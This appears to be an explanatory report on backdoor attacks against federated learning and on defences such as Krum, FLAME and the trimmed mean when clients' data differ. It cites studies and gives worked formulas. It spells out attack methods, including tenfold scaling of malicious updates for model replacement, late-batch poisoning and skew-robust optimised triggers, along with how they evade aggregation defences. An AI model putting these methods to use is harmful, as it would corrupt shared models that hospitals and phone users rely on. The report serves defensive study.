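# Backdoor defences for federated learning when clients' data differ

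## What are federated learning, non-IID data and a backdoor?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines these changes into one shared model. A Google team, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the messages they type are good training material but private. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, list Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" among the early uses. They distinguish a cross-device setting, with up to ten billion phones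 or sensors, from a cross-silo setting, where perhaps 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together.

Federated learning is attractive because it keeps clients' training data private, but this also means the server cannot inspect that data. A malicious client can therefore train on doctored examples and plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. Most defences rely on assumptions about the clients' data or about what the server holds, and stating those assumptions exactly requires some terminology.

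### One round of training

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It repeats the same round hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The server picks a random set of clients, $S_t$.
2. It sends them the current global model $w_t$, which is a long list of parameters.
3. Each client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and subtracts $w_t$ from the result. The difference is its update, $\Delta_t^k$.
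4. The clients send their updates to the server, which averages them. This step is aggregation.
5. The server adds the average to the global model, and the next round begins.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, put the last two steps into one formula, which amounts to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\,\Delta_t^k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N_t},$$

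where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, $N_t$ is the number of examples that the round's clients hold between them, and $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of those examples. With $\eta = 1$ the new global model is simply the weighted average of the clients' local models. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100, and the server has only the client's word for the 300. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, therefore give every client in a round the same weight, so that an attacker gains nothing by overstating the size of its dataset.

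In plain FedAvg, the server receives a vector of numbers and an example count from each client. For the small digit-recognition network that McMahan and colleagues trained, the vector had 1,663,370 entries. The server does not receive the examples, their labels or a record of how the client trained, but the vector can still reveal a good deal about the client's data. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a next-word model with a separate parameter for each word in its vocabulary, where the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words the user recently typed.

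### Ways in which clients' data differ

IID stands for "independent and identically distributed". Client data are IID if they look as though someone had pooled all the examples and distributed them among the clients at random. McMahan and colleagues express this in terms of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to lower. If the data are IID, a model's expected loss on one client's data equals its loss on everyone's data. If this equality doesn't hold, the data are non-IID, or heterogeneous, and the loss on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the loss on everyone's.

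Avent and colleagues describe each client $i$ as drawing inputs $x$ and labels $y$ from its own distribution $P_i(x, y)$. Writing that as $P_i(y)\,P_i(x \mid y)$ separates the main cases:

- **Label skew:** the class frequencies $P_i(y)$ differ. Photos of kangaroos come mostly from Australia and from zoos.
- **Domain skew:** inputs of the same class look different, so $P_i(x \mid y)$ differs. Parked cars have snow on them in some places and never in others.
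- **Quantity skew:** some clients hold far more examples than others.

Clients can also disagree about the right label for the same input, as happens with sentiment or word prediction. An honest client with unusual labels can then be hard for the server to distinguish from an attacker who mislabels on purpose.

Terms for the ways clients' data differ are not settled. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) divides them into quantity, label and feature skew, and notes that feature skew, which is roughly what this report calls domain skew, is much harder to measure than label skew. A survey, *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), found no agreement on how to classify or quantify the differences, and found that research concentrates on label skew. Of the papers it reviewed that studied label skew, 60.3% did not mention quantity skew,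 even where their way of splitting the data produced it as a side effect.

### Simulating the differences

Few researchers have access to real clients, so most take a public dataset and split it artificially. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave two shards to each of 100 clients. Most clients ended up with images of only two digits. They called this split "pathological", a name still used for partitions that leave each client with very few classes. Even with no attacker, their network needed 350 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on this split, compared with 34 on shuffled data, when clients made one local pass in batches of ten.

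The other common method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to one. Smaller values of the distribution's concentration parameter, alpha, make the mixes more skewed. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used this method to split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. Their splits ranged from clients with identical mixes to clients with a single class each.

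According to *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), it is common to draw each client's class shares from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\mathbf{1}_K$ is a vector of $K$ ones. The chance that two random examples from the same client share a class is then $(\alpha+1)/(K\alpha+1)$. The table gives this chance for ten classes and 500 images per client, and its last column shows an illustrative client.

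| Alpha | Chance that two of a client's images share a class | Classes with less than one image, on average | Images per class, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | about 5 of 10 | 350, 110, 35, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | about 1 of 10 | 200, 110, 75, 50, 30, 18, 10, 5, 2, 0 |
| 100 | 10% | none | 58, 55, 53, 52, 51, 49, 48, 46, 45, 43 |

At alpha = 100 the data are IID for practical purposes. At 0.1 a client's data are about as skewed as in the pathological split, where two equally common classes would give 50% in the second column. The middle row, 0.5, is a very common setting. A typical client there still holds at least a few examples of most classes, although *Rethinking LoRA* calls the setting severe, so a defence that works at 0.5 may fail at 0.1.

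Alphas from different papers are also not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply alpha by each class's overall frequency, which is one tenth for ten equal classes, so their alpha of 1 produces the skew that the table shows for 0.1. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) does the same. Other work, such as *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), instead uses a Dirichlet draw to divide each class among the clients, so the clients also hold different amounts of data. At alpha = 0.05, each client in that paper has only two or three classes. Dao and colleagues found that different backdoor papers used alphas of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which is one of several reasons the papers' results are hard to compare.

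None of these settings controls domain skew. To create it, *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) adds different amounts of noise to different clients' images, or uses data that naturally differs between clients. The usual example of such data is FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client is one writer, with that person's slant and stroke width.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

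In a backdoor attack on federated learning, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, and a target label, and tries to make the global model give that label to any input that carries the trigger. Attacks that try to ruin the model altogether can be detected from its falling accuracy, but a backdoor attack leaves the model's ordinary behaviour intact. In an example from Avent and colleagues, training images of green cars carry a small visual mark and the label "bird", and the trained model then labels green cars with that mark as birds. The trigger can also be a natural feature, so that the model labels every green car as a bird and nobody has to alter the image. In text, the trigger can be a phrase. Dao and colleagues trained a word-prediction model to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious".

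Two numbers describe the outcome. Main-task accuracy (MA) is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, counting only inputs that belong to some other class. Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\; y \neq y'}\big[\Pr(\Phi(t(x)) = y')\big],$$

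where $\Phi$ is the model, $t$ adds the trigger and $y'$ is the target label. The condition $y \neq y'$ matters. Without it, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on ten balanced classes, merely for recognising the target class correctly.

A model's MA and ASR can both be high. When Gai and colleagues tested undefended FedAvg on CIFAR-10 against BadNets, an attack that uses a fixed patch, the model had an MA of 78.87% and an ASR of 96.11%. MA can also be low without an attack. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues with no attackers, FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to around 35% under strong label skew when five clients took part in each round, compared with 86% for a model trained on the pooled data.

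Evaluating a defence that rejects clients requires a third number, the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest clients it wrongly treats as malicious. Suppose ten clients take part in a round, one of them malicious, and the defence rejects that one and three honest clients. It has caught the only attacker, but its false-positive rate is three in nine, or 33%, and the model loses what it could have learned from those three clients. Dao and colleagues measure this rate in rounds without any attacker. Such rounds are common. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random for each round, about a third of rounds have none.

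### What the attacker can do, and what the server may look at

Most of the literature shares a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what each party can do. The server is honest, and most clients train as instructed. The rest are malicious and may work together. Each malicious client fully controls its own training, so it can alter its data, labels, training settings and the update it sends. Like every client, it also receives the global model whenever the server selects it. In *BackFed*, the attacker holds 10% of the clients and knows neither the other clients' data nor the server's aggregation rule. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, is harder to defend against.

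How hard it is to compromise that 10% of clients depends on the setting. Sun and colleagues estimate that a realistic phone deployment has ten million devices or more, of which 100 to 1,000 take part in each round. To control 10% of them all, an attacker would have to compromise at least a million phones, but in a federation of ten hospitals the attacker would need only one.

In the threat model in *BackFed*, the server can also read each client's update, which many defences require. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol designed for privacy, prevents this. In the basic version that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the values 5, 8 and 2. The first and second share the mask 4, the first and third share 7, and the second and third share 1.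 The first sends 5 + 4 + 7 = 16, the second 8 − 4 + 1 = 5, and the third 2 − 7 − 1 = −6. The masks cancel when the server adds these up, so it gets the true total, 15, but it can't work out the separate values from the messages. The real protocol does this for every parameter, with arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit so that the masked values look uniformly random. Further steps let the server recover the sum when some clients drop out midway.

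FedAvg needs only sums, so it works unchanged with secure aggregation. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Google's account of its production system, reports that the server's computation grows with the square of the number of users, which limited each secure sum to hundreds of users. The system therefore sums within groups and combines the group totals. Newer protocols such as *DisAgg* (2026) aim to make the process more efficient. A server that sees only a total cannot pick out a bad update within it, so a defence that inspects individual updates must either do without standard secure aggregation or find a way to inspect them under encryption.

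### Where a defence can act

Dao and colleagues sort defences by when in a training round they act. Client-side defences change how honest clients train, for instance by having them reconstruct likely triggers and train the model to ignore them. Pre-aggregation defences examine the updates and discard suspicious ones; FLAME, which groups updates by similarity, is a widely used example. In-aggregation defences replace the plain average with a rule that gives outlying updates less influence, such as taking the median of each parameter. Post-aggregation defences repair the global model by adding a little random noise or removing the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. A single system can act at more than one point. Gai and colleagues' CLIP-Fed, for example, filters updates before aggregation and then retrains the combined model with help from a vision-language model, which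 is trained to match images with text.

Gai and colleagues attribute the weakness of most existing defences to two assumptions. Methods that compare clients with one another, such as FLAME, assume that honest clients hold similar data, so their updates resemble each other and a malicious update stands out. Methods that check clients against a reference, such as FLTrust, assume that the server holds a clean dataset of trusted, correctly labelled examples of the task.

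## How does a malicious client plant a backdoor, and does varied client data help it?

Both assumptions concern the difference between honest and malicious updates, and the size of that difference depends on the attacker's method. In the simplest attack, the attacker only alters the client's training data. In others, the attacker enlarges the update, targets inputs that honest clients rarely hold, divides the work among several clients, or searches for a more effective trigger. Varied client data can both hinder and help these attacks. Under plain averaging, label skew makes a simple backdoor harder to plant. But skew also makes honest updates differ more from one another, so a malicious one is harder to pick out, and a careful attacker can compensate for the weaker backdoor.

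### Poisoning the local data

In a data-poisoning attack, the malicious client trains as the server asks, but on doctored data. It adds the trigger to some of its examples, gives them the target label and mixes them with ordinary examples, which keep main-task accuracy up and teach the model to react only to the trigger. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), for example, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues put 20 backdoor images in each batch of 64.

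Averaging weakens this attack. When ten clients are weighted equally, a change made by only one enters the global model at a tenth of its size, and honest training in later rounds shrinks it further. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues had one client poison its data in a single round, the attack failed. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning required 20% of the clients to match what the researchers' stronger attack, model replacement, achieved with 1%.

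Data poisoning works better when malicious clients take part in round after round. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave an attacker four of 100 clients and did not scale up their updates. The attack success rate (ASR) reached 90% in calibration runs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images.

### Replacing the global model

Model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, gets around averaging by enlarging the update. Suppose that ten clients with equal weight take part in a round, that the server's learning rate is 1, and that client 10 is malicious. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$, starting from the current global model $w_t$, and wants the next global model to be $X$. The round produces

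$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{9}\Delta_t^k + \Delta_t^{10}\Big).$$

Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_t^{10} = 10\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{9}\Delta_t^k.$$

The attacker can't see the other nine updates, so it leaves out the sum and sends $10\,(X - w_t)$, which is ten times its real update. The new global model is then

$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\Delta_t^k.$$

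The attack therefore misses $X$ by exactly the honest clients' contribution to that round. This contribution is large early in training, because most clients push the model in the same direction, and becomes small near convergence, as the honest updates almost cancel. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that non-IID data may still leave each client's model far from the global one, but the argument holds as long as these deviations cancel in the sum.

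Suppose a parameter is 2.0 in the global model and 2.3 in the attacker's, and the server averages updates from the attacker and nine honest clients. The attacker's ordinary update of 0.3 would move the parameter by only 0.03, but scaling the update tenfold to 3.0 moves it by the full 0.3. If the nine honest updates add up to 0.1, the parameter ends at 2.31, close to the attacker's value. If each honest update is 0.5, as might happen early in training, it ends at 2.75.

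The factor of ten assumes equal weights and a full server step. In the FedAvg formula's notation, the factor is $1/(\eta\,p_k)$, so with a full step, a client with 5% of the round's examples would need a factor of 20. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 100 in both of their main tasks. In the CIFAR-10 task, ten clients took part in each round and the server moved a tenth of the way towards their average. In the word-prediction task, 100 clients took part in each round and the server took a full step.

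Their CIFAR-10 backdoors used natural features as triggers: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of vertically striped walls. The attacker's goal was to make the model label all of these "bird". One malicious client in one round raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, with no loss on the main task. The test was narrow because the researchers measured success on rotated and cropped copies of three held-out images, and only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature. The word-prediction task involved 83,293 Reddit users. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of them, about eight people, reached a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. Matching this with data poisoning took 400 malicious participants according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or roughly 2,000, according to its results.

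An attacker may struggle to meet the conditions for model replacement. The server has to select the malicious client when the model is near convergence, and the attacker needs a fair idea of the server's learning rate and of how much data the other clients hold. A smaller scaling factor than the formula requires can still work, but scaling does not always add much. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, multiplied malicious updates by five and by ten and found only a slightly higher ASR, along with lower main-task accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls the attack highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. A server that can inspect updates can also easily spot one ten times the usual size, and a cap on update size makes the attack less effective. Most of the more recent experiments below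 do not scale updates.

### Targeting rare inputs

A backdoor lasts longer when honest clients have little data that contradicts it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw signs of this in 2018, when their striped-wall backdoor outlasted their green-car one. They suspected this was because green cars were closer to the honest clients' data. In their word-prediction task, backdoors attached to common sentences faded sooner than those attached to unusual ones.

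Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, based an attack on this idea. They call a set of labelled examples a *p*-edge-case set if each input has a probability of at most *p* under the clients' overall data distribution, where *p* is small but greater than zero. They exclude zero because inputs entirely outside the distribution are easier to detect. One of their sets has photos of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", and another has positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled "negative". A normal model would usually classify such inputs correctly, but few honest clients have any, so honest updates do little to undo the wrong label.

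Data poisoning alone can then be enough to plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues also tried stronger attacks, in which the malicious client controls its own training and keeps its model close to the global one, with or without model replacement. They report that the backdoors took hold in image classification, character recognition, sentiment analysis and next-word prediction when 0.5% to 1% of all clients were malicious. Such a backdoor harms few people, but it can harm one group in particular, such as people in traditional dress or with a handwriting style that is rare in the training data.

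A year earlier, Sun and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs. Each of their 3,383 clients held about 100 images of digits handwritten by a different person. The attacker tried to make the model classify 7s by certain writers as 1s. With 30 clients in each round, they compared an attacker who appeared in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all clients being malicious, with one who appeared in every tenth round, equivalent to 0.33%. The attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious clients, and the attack weakened once that share fell below 1%.

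Targeting more writers, up to 50 instead of 10, also made the attack harder. The model had to fit a wider range of handwriting, and more of the honest clients held 7s that corrected it. This was an early test on data that differ naturally between clients, but Sun and colleagues did not repeat the attack on shuffled data, so their results don't isolate the effect of varied handwriting.

### Splitting the trigger among several clients

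An attacker with several clients can divide the trigger among them. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, for example one of four short bars, and the attacker later shows the finished model all four. The DBA paper reported that the resulting backdoor was stronger, more persistent and harder to detect than one planted by a single attacker with the whole trigger. DBA is now a standard attack for testing defences.

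Lian and colleagues argue that this comparison changed two things at once, because DBA splits the trigger and also uses more attackers. They reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that gave the whole trigger to the same number of attackers as a control. They ran that control in 875 paired training runs, 20 of which did not finish. In the basic set-up, 100 clients held CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images with a Dirichlet alpha of 0.5, and ten took part in each round. They compared three attacks: one client with the whole trigger, four clients each with the whole trigger, and four clients each with one piece. Everything else stayed the same, including the order in which the server selected clients.

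The number of attackers affected the ASR far more than whether they split the trigger. Going from one attacker to four, or to 14 in some runs, raised the ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, and the increase held for every random seed in every configuration. Where Lian and colleagues had tuned the whole-trigger and split-trigger versions equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. On two small networks where they had chosen the amount of local training to suit the whole trigger, the split version trailed by up to 56.1 points, but this gap disappeared once both versions trained for longer.

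DBA's original advantage has the same explanation. In a partial replication of its setting, Lian and colleagues stopped the attack and let honest clients train for 100 more rounds. The remaining ASR was 8.5 points higher when four clients had each used a piece of the trigger than when one client had attacked once, in line with DBA's claim. It was 22.8 points higher when four clients had each used the whole trigger, and a single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of that result.

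Whether splitting helps depends on where the pieces sit in the image. DBA places its bars close together, and in that layout splitting lowered the attack's score by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, measured after 100 honest rounds. When the same bars were moved to the four corners of the image, splitting raised the score by 16.6 points. Lian and colleagues don't know whether the distance between the bars or their position causes the difference.

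Splitting the trigger also changes what the model learns. After split training, the best single piece worked a median of 86% as well as the whole trigger across models, compared with 19% when the attackers had trained on the whole trigger. No model needed all the pieces. A split attack therefore plants several partly working triggers, and testing only the whole trigger can miss some of them. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that used DBA as a benchmark, and none had tested single pieces.

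Splitting the trigger did not help malicious updates get past the defences in their tests. On CIFAR-10, the whole-trigger attack had an ASR of 9.4% to 27.7% and the split attack 3.0% to 8.8% under FLAME, FLTrust and Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates that lie closest to one another. However, the corner-split backdoor survived repair of the finished model better than the whole trigger did. After Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs likely triggers and retrains the model to ignore them, its ASR was 58.4%, against 35.4% for the whole trigger in the same layout. In these repair tests, no piece of the trigger kept working after the full trigger had failed.

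These results come from patch triggers on images, with five seeds per configuration. Every configuration used an alpha of 0.5, so the results don't show whether skew helps the attacker.

### Durable backdoors and better triggers

Neurotoxin tries to get more out of each malicious update by making the backdoor last longer. According to *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), it confines the malicious change to parameters to which the model is relatively insensitive, where honest training is less likely to overwrite it. It seems to need a longer attack or more malicious clients to work. In *DOPA*'s tests on CIFAR-10, with an attack lasting 50 rounds, one Neurotoxin client out of 100 achieved an ASR below 1% under FedAvg, and ten achieved 63.5%. Lian and colleagues' own version of Neurotoxin did not match an ordinary single attacker, though they warn that it may perform worse than a well-tuned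 original. Evidence on durability is generally thin, since 12 of the 19 studies they reviewed did not measure how much of the backdoor remained after the malicious clients had left.

Layer-targeted attacks first find the network layers the backdoor depends on most, then concentrate their changes there. This strengthens the backdoor and does less damage to ordinary accuracy.

Another group of attacks, including A3FL, optimises the trigger itself, adjusting the pattern until it already pushes the model towards the target label. The poisoned update then has to change the model less than it would with a fixed patch, where local training has to teach the model an arbitrary association. DOPA, an attack by Qin and colleagues, extends this idea to clients with varied data. It makes several copies of the global model and briefly trains each on a different part of the attacker's own data, at a different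 learning rate, to simulate honest clients whose training goes in different directions. It then searches for one trigger that works on all the copies, since such a trigger is more likely to keep working whichever clients the server selects next.

Optimised patterns look artificial, and an attacker may prefer a trigger that people can wear or put up in the street. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photos of faces, and trained a hair-colour classifier to output "black" whenever sunglasses were present. They also put a small blue cap above stop signs. With two malicious clients out of eight, the ASR under FedAvg was 81.3% or 91.7% on hair colour, depending on the network, and 100% on traffic signs.

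Herath and colleagues also designed a special training objective for the malicious clients, but it added little under plain averaging. Ordinary poisoning with the same edited images reached ASRs of 77.2%, 91.6% and 96.6%. As in the split-trigger study, the share of malicious clients mattered a great deal. In a ten-client version of the hair-colour task, the ASR rose steadily as this share grew from 10% to 40%, reaching 100% at the highest share.

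### Skewed data weakens a careless attacker

Few of these studies varied how much the clients' data differed. Zawad and colleagues made that their main question. They measured label skew with a heterogeneity index,

$$\mathrm{HI}(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C_{\max}-1},$$

where $c$ is the largest number of classes that any client may hold and $C_{\max}$ is the number of classes in the dataset. The index is 0 when clients may hold every class and 1 when each holds only one. With ten classes, McMahan's "pathological" split of two classes per client comes to 0.89.

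The researchers ran the attack on three datasets: FEMNIST characters with 179 clients, CIFAR-10 with 200, and Sent140, a set of tweets labelled positive or negative, with 50. In each round, half of the participating clients were malicious, and half the examples in each malicious client's batches carried the trigger. For every level of skew, they repeated the attack ten times, each time giving the malicious clients a different mix of classes.

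As skew rose, the median ASR fell and the results of the ten repeats varied more. Splits based on Gaussian and Dirichlet distributions showed the same pattern. Zawad and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A client with only a few classes learns the features of those classes very strongly, so the trigger is weak by comparison.

Results varied between repeats, suggesting that the malicious clients' own data had a major influence. When Zawad and colleagues varied the number of attackers, the amount of poisoned data and the attackers' mix of classes together, they found no clear benefit from more attackers or more poison. Lian and colleagues found that extra attackers always helped, but they kept every client's data fixed while adding attackers, so each new attacker brought its own poisoned data. Zawad and colleagues instead divided a fixed amount of poisoned data among the attackers,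 and the change in class mix could easily have hidden any benefit from having more of them.

The decline under skew is therefore real in these experiments, but half of the clients in each round were malicious. Most studies assume 10% or fewer, and these experiments can't show how much protection skew gives at that level.

### How an attacker can recover

The same paper shows that the protection is fragile, partly because an attacker can choose when the poisoned examples appear in a client's local training. Zawad and colleagues spread the poisoned examples evenly over ten batches, or put the same number into the first, middle or last five. The attack worked best when they were in the last five, because later batches had less chance to overwrite what the model had learned from them. Poisoning only the final batch worked about as well with 80% less poisoned data, and its advantage over even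 spreading grew as the clients' data became more skewed.

The attacker's mix of classes matters too. Zawad and colleagues compared it with the mix in the whole training set using the chi-squared distance,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i},$$

where $E_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ in the training data and $O_i$ its frequency in the attacker's data. If ten classes are equally common overall, and frequencies are written as shares, an attacker with the same mix scores 0. One with two equally common classes scores 4, and one with a single class scores 9. Lower distances went with a higher ASR, and a well-matched attacker could outdo one with more poisoned data and a worse match.

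A client that holds only a few classes can't choose a better mix of data. In *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) had the malicious client generate the missing data instead. It trains an image generator and uses the global model, which it receives anyway, to judge whether the generated images resemble the missing classes. Mei and colleagues report that adding these images raised the ASR of ordinary backdoor attacks by 20% to 60% on non-IID data. The skew had therefore weakened the attack partly because the attacker lacked data, which it could generate without breaking into any other client.

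Skew also makes a malicious client harder to detect. Zawad and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the last-layer weights of each client's model and those of the previous global model. This measure is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. When clients had similar data, honest clients' models stayed close to the global model. As skew grew, their similarity dropped and spread out until it overlapped with that of the malicious clients, so no cut-off could separate the two groups cleanly. Some honest clients could look more abnormal than the attackers.

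Zawad and colleagues tried three remedies on a small scale:

- **Retraining on server data.** The server keeps an IID dataset a tenth the size of the whole training set and trains each client's model on it before aggregation. The ASR fell from 76% to 26% on CIFAR-10, from 96% to 21% on FEMNIST, and from 100% to 36% on Sent140.
- **Spacing out selection.** A client has to wait a minimum number of rounds before the server can select it again, which gives the backdoor time to fade. With a wait of ten rounds the ASR was still 83% to 100%. With 20 rounds it was 16% to 23%.
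- **Hiding the overall class mix.** The server misleads attackers about the mix of classes in the training data, so that they match their poisoned data to the wrong target. The average ASR fell from 80% to 46%.

Each defence has a practical obstacle. For retraining, the server needs a lot of representative data and must see each client's model, but secure aggregation hides individual models. Spacing out selection limits the size of a round. If 200 clients must each wait 20 rounds, the server can use only ten per round on average, half as many as in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, so some of the improvement may come from the changed training schedule. Hiding the class mix works only while the attacker believes the false mix.

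### A newer test with a single attacker

Qin and colleagues' 2025 experiments used a more realistic attacker, who controlled one client out of 100, with ten taking part in each round. They compared mild label skew (alpha = 0.9) with extreme skew (alpha = 0.1) on CIFAR-10. The attack lasted 50 rounds, so the server would select the malicious client about five times. The table gives the average ASR over the next ten rounds for two attacks with optimised triggers. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

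| Aggregation | A3FL, mild skew | A3FL, extreme skew | DOPA, mild skew | DOPA, extreme skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.2% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 13.4% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| FLTrust | 25.3% | 2.6% | 46.0% | 37.9% |
| FLAME | 8.1% | 11.8% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Krum | 11.2% | 70.6% | 42.8% | 46.9% |

The FedAvg row is consistent with Zawad and colleagues. Extreme skew nearly defeated A3FL, whose trigger isn't designed for differences between clients, but it made no difference to DOPA, which is designed to handle them. If this result holds up, a server that uses plain averaging can't count on varied data for protection. The evidence is slim, since the table covers only one dataset and two levels of skew, and it reports averages without showing how much they vary between runs. With only about five chances to attack, luck in the selection of clients could affect the results.

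Under Krum, skew had the opposite effect on A3FL, raising its ASR from 11.2% to 70.6%. A likely reason is that Krum selects one client's update and uses it without averaging it with the others. If honest clients hold similar data, their updates cluster together and Krum usually picks one of them. Skew scatters the honest updates, which gives the attacker's update a better chance of being picked.

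## Why do defences that compare clients need them to be alike?

Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and FLAME all work only if honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble malicious ones, which is less true when data are non-IID. FoolsGold instead relies on honest clients differing from one another and malicious ones being alike.

### Krum

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed Krum for distributed training, in which many machines train one model together. Krum is meant to tolerate "Byzantine" machines, which may send anything because of a crash, an error or an attack. They proved that a single Byzantine machine can set a weighted average to any value, which is also why model replacement works.

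An obvious alternative is to pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding attackers can defeat that rule. One sends an enormous vector, which drags the centre of the whole set towards it, and the other sends a vector at the new centre. Krum therefore counts only each vector's nearest neighbours. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, client $i$ gets the score

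$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is its update and $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ clients whose updates lie closest to it. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. It has to choose $f$ in advance.

The proof that this is safe turns on what happens when Krum picks a malicious update. That update's score is no higher than any honest client's, so it must lie about as close to the honest updates as they lie to one another. If the honest updates are close together, the malicious one can do little harm. Blanchard and colleagues secure this by assuming that honest machines send "independent identically distributed random vectors" whose average is the true gradient $g$, the vector that gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Their guarantee requires

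$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|,$$

where $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest vector from $g$, and $\eta$ is a factor that depends on the numbers of clients and attackers. For ten clients with two attackers, $\eta$ is exactly 6. Honest vectors may then typically stray from $g$ by no more than a sixth of its length.

The operator of a data centre can arrange this by giving every machine random examples from the same pool. If the spread is still too wide, larger batches average out the chance differences. A batch 100 times as large cuts $\sigma$ tenfold. In federated learning the server can't redistribute the data, and a client that holds only two classes sends a gradient based only on those two classes, whatever its batch size. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how data are spread across machines as a possible cause of Byzantine failures, but in federated learning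 a client with unusual data is ordinary rather than faulty.

### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat every parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value that the clients sent for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest:

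$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_k} x,$$

where $U_k$ is the set of values left for parameter $k$.

A minority of attackers can't push the median outside the range of the honest values, but they can shift it within that range. The damage therefore depends on how far apart the honest values lie. Yin and colleagues assume that each client holds the same number of examples, $s$, "each of which is sampled independently from" one common distribution. Honest clients then differ only by chance, and the spread between them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{s}$, so four times as much data halves it. For strongly convex losses, which have a single, well-rounded minimum, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

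$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where $a$ is the share of malicious clients. The first term is the attackers' effect and the second is ordinary sampling error.

Assuming a common distribution made the problem precise enough for Yin and colleagues to work out the best accuracy that any rule could reach under attack. They showed that no method can beat this rate. If clients draw from different distributions, however, part of the spread between them remains no matter how much data each client collects, and attackers can keep hiding in it.

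### An example with ten clients

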